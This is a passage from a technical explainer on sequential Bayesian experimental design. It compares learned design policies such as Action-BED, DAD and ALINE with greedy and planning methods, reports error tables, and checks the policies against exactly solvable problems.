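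Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat greedy methods. Blau and colleagues also study an experiment that measures how many prey a predator eats, where the design is the initial number of prey. After ten experiments, their policy gains 4.46 and the best greedy method gains 4.52, a difference smaller than the standard error. The network may have summarised the history poorly, or the greedy method may already be close to optimal. Without the optimal value, they can't tell which. However, the learned policy chooses each design in 0.0015 seconds, while the greedy method takes 81 seconds.

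### Learning the final decision as well

Rossa and colleagues remove the last nested calculation by training a second network to make the final decision. If a is a rule that turns the complete history into a decision, the problem becomes

min over π and a of E[ loss of a(h_N) when the truth is θ ].

The only remaining average is over simulated experiments, so the experimenter needs neither a posterior nor a formula for the likelihood. Training the network to minimize the squared error between its estimates and the true values in the simulations makes it approximate the posterior mean.

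Rossa and colleagues compare this method, Action-BED, with DAD and with ALINE, a more recent method that trains a design policy and an approximate posterior together. DAD and ALINE both maximise information. For a fair comparison, they also train a decision network for each on the data its policy collects. The table shows the mean squared error in three tasks and the percentage of wrong answers in a fourth, where the policy has to recognise a handwritten digit from five small patches of the image.

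| Task | Action-BED | DAD | ALINE | Random designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signal sources | 0.0055 | 0.056 | 0.0021 | 0.224 |
| Pendulum | 0.0060 | 0.0072 | 0.0235 | 0.0290 |
| Double pendulum | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00112 | 0.00200 |
| Handwritten digit | 2.6% | 18.2% | 8.4% | 28.6% |

ALINE is best at locating the sources, but takes about 49 hours to train, compared with 20 for Action-BED. In the digit task, DAD has to maximise information about the whole image, because there is no formula for the probability of a patch given only the digit. A version of DAD that doesn't need this formula can maximise information about the digit itself, and has an error rate of 4.9%.

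More information doesn't always mean a smaller loss. When Rossa and colleagues train Action-BED on a loss that puts more weight on reducing errors that are already small, its information gain in the task with two sources is at least 17.1, higher than that of either method that maximises information. But its mean squared error is 0.028, five times that of the version trained on squared error. Its typical errors are much smaller than that version's, but it occasionally makes a large one.

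This result also shows that separate training runs can agree closely and still fall well short of the best policy. Foster and colleagues trained 16 separate networks on the same kind of task, also with two sources and 30 measurements. The average lower bound was 10.91, with a standard error of 0.014, and the average upper bound was 12.47. Five years later, Action-BED gained at least 4.6 more than that upper bound.

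The decision network is reliable only for histories like those its own design policy produces. When Rossa and colleagues paired design and decision networks from different training runs, the results were substantially worse. An experimenter who departs from the planned designs should therefore calculate the final estimate another way.

### Constraints and models that change after training

A learned policy also depends on the conditions simulated in training. Guo and colleagues point out that new costs or limits on movement can make a different policy optimal. Even forbidding some designs gives the network histories that were absent from its training. Their planning method therefore uses a learned policy only to supply the initial designs for its tree of outcomes, then improves them under the current constraints. A second network approximates the posterior throughout the tree. In a search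 for a signal source with limited movement, starting one tree from the learned policy gives better results than starting ten from random designs, and takes much less time.

In the experiment with a limited budget for changing the baskets, Blau and colleagues' method gains 4.93 with the smaller budget and ALINE gains 4.46, compared with 5.26 for planning one step and 7.03 for planning two. Most of the advantage of two-step planning therefore comes from looking ahead, and a small part comes from knowing about the budget. The learned policies had no information about the budget, but an experimenter who expects such a limit can include the remaining budget in the network's input and vary it during training. Planning during the experiment is most useful for constraints that nobody anticipated. It is slower than using the learned policies, which take less than a tenth of a second in this task.

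If the simulator is wrong, training finds a policy for the wrong experiment. Planning and greedy methods rely on the model too, but with them an experimenter who discovers a mistake halfway through can correct the model and continue, whereas a fully trained policy must be retrained. Since DAD doesn't compute a posterior during the experiment, the experimenter also has to check separately whether the data fit the model.

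### Checks against exact solutions

A few problems are simple enough that a learned policy can be compared with the true optimum. Shen and Huan use Huan and Marzouk's problem of two measurements with normal noise, where the exact optimum is 0.783. Over 10,000 simulated pairs of measurements, their policy averages 0.775, with a standard error of 0.006. The regression method has the same average but takes 837 seconds to train, compared with 24 for the learned policy. It then takes nearly seven hours to choose the designs for all 10,000 pairs, which the learned policy does in 4 seconds.

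Cheng and Huan solve a similar problem in which the experimenter may also stop early. The exact policy always uses the largest permitted design, so the only remaining choice is when to stop. If each experiment reduces the reward by 0.25, it is best to stop after two experiments, which gives an expected reward of 2.047, compared with 1.953 after one, 1.999 after three and 1.892 after four.

With plain training, the policy often learns to stop experimenting too soon. Its designs are poor at first, so continuing seems to have little value. Once it learns to stop, it never simulates the later experiments that would teach it better designs, much as the policy with two coins never learns what to do after coin 1. Cheng and Huan correct this by ignoring most of the policy's decisions to stop at the start of training, then gradually following more of them. This gives more reliable results, although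 the policy still doesn't quite match the exact stopping point because the rewards for stopping after one, two or three experiments are so similar.

The correction matters more in a search for a chemical leak with up to four measurements. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, plain training produces a policy that takes three measurements and does no better than always taking four. The gradual version earns a higher reward.

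Neither exact problem tests whether a network learns to use feedback, because the outcomes don't affect the best designs or when to stop. The two-armed trial with 100 patients would be a stronger test. An experimenter could train a network on it and compare the network's average number of successes with the exact 64.9. Foster and colleagues' example with one source and two measurements is also small enough to solve very accurately when the goal is an accurate final estimate. With 100 grid values for each design, each outcome and the source's position, backward induction would take about ten billion likelihood evaluations.
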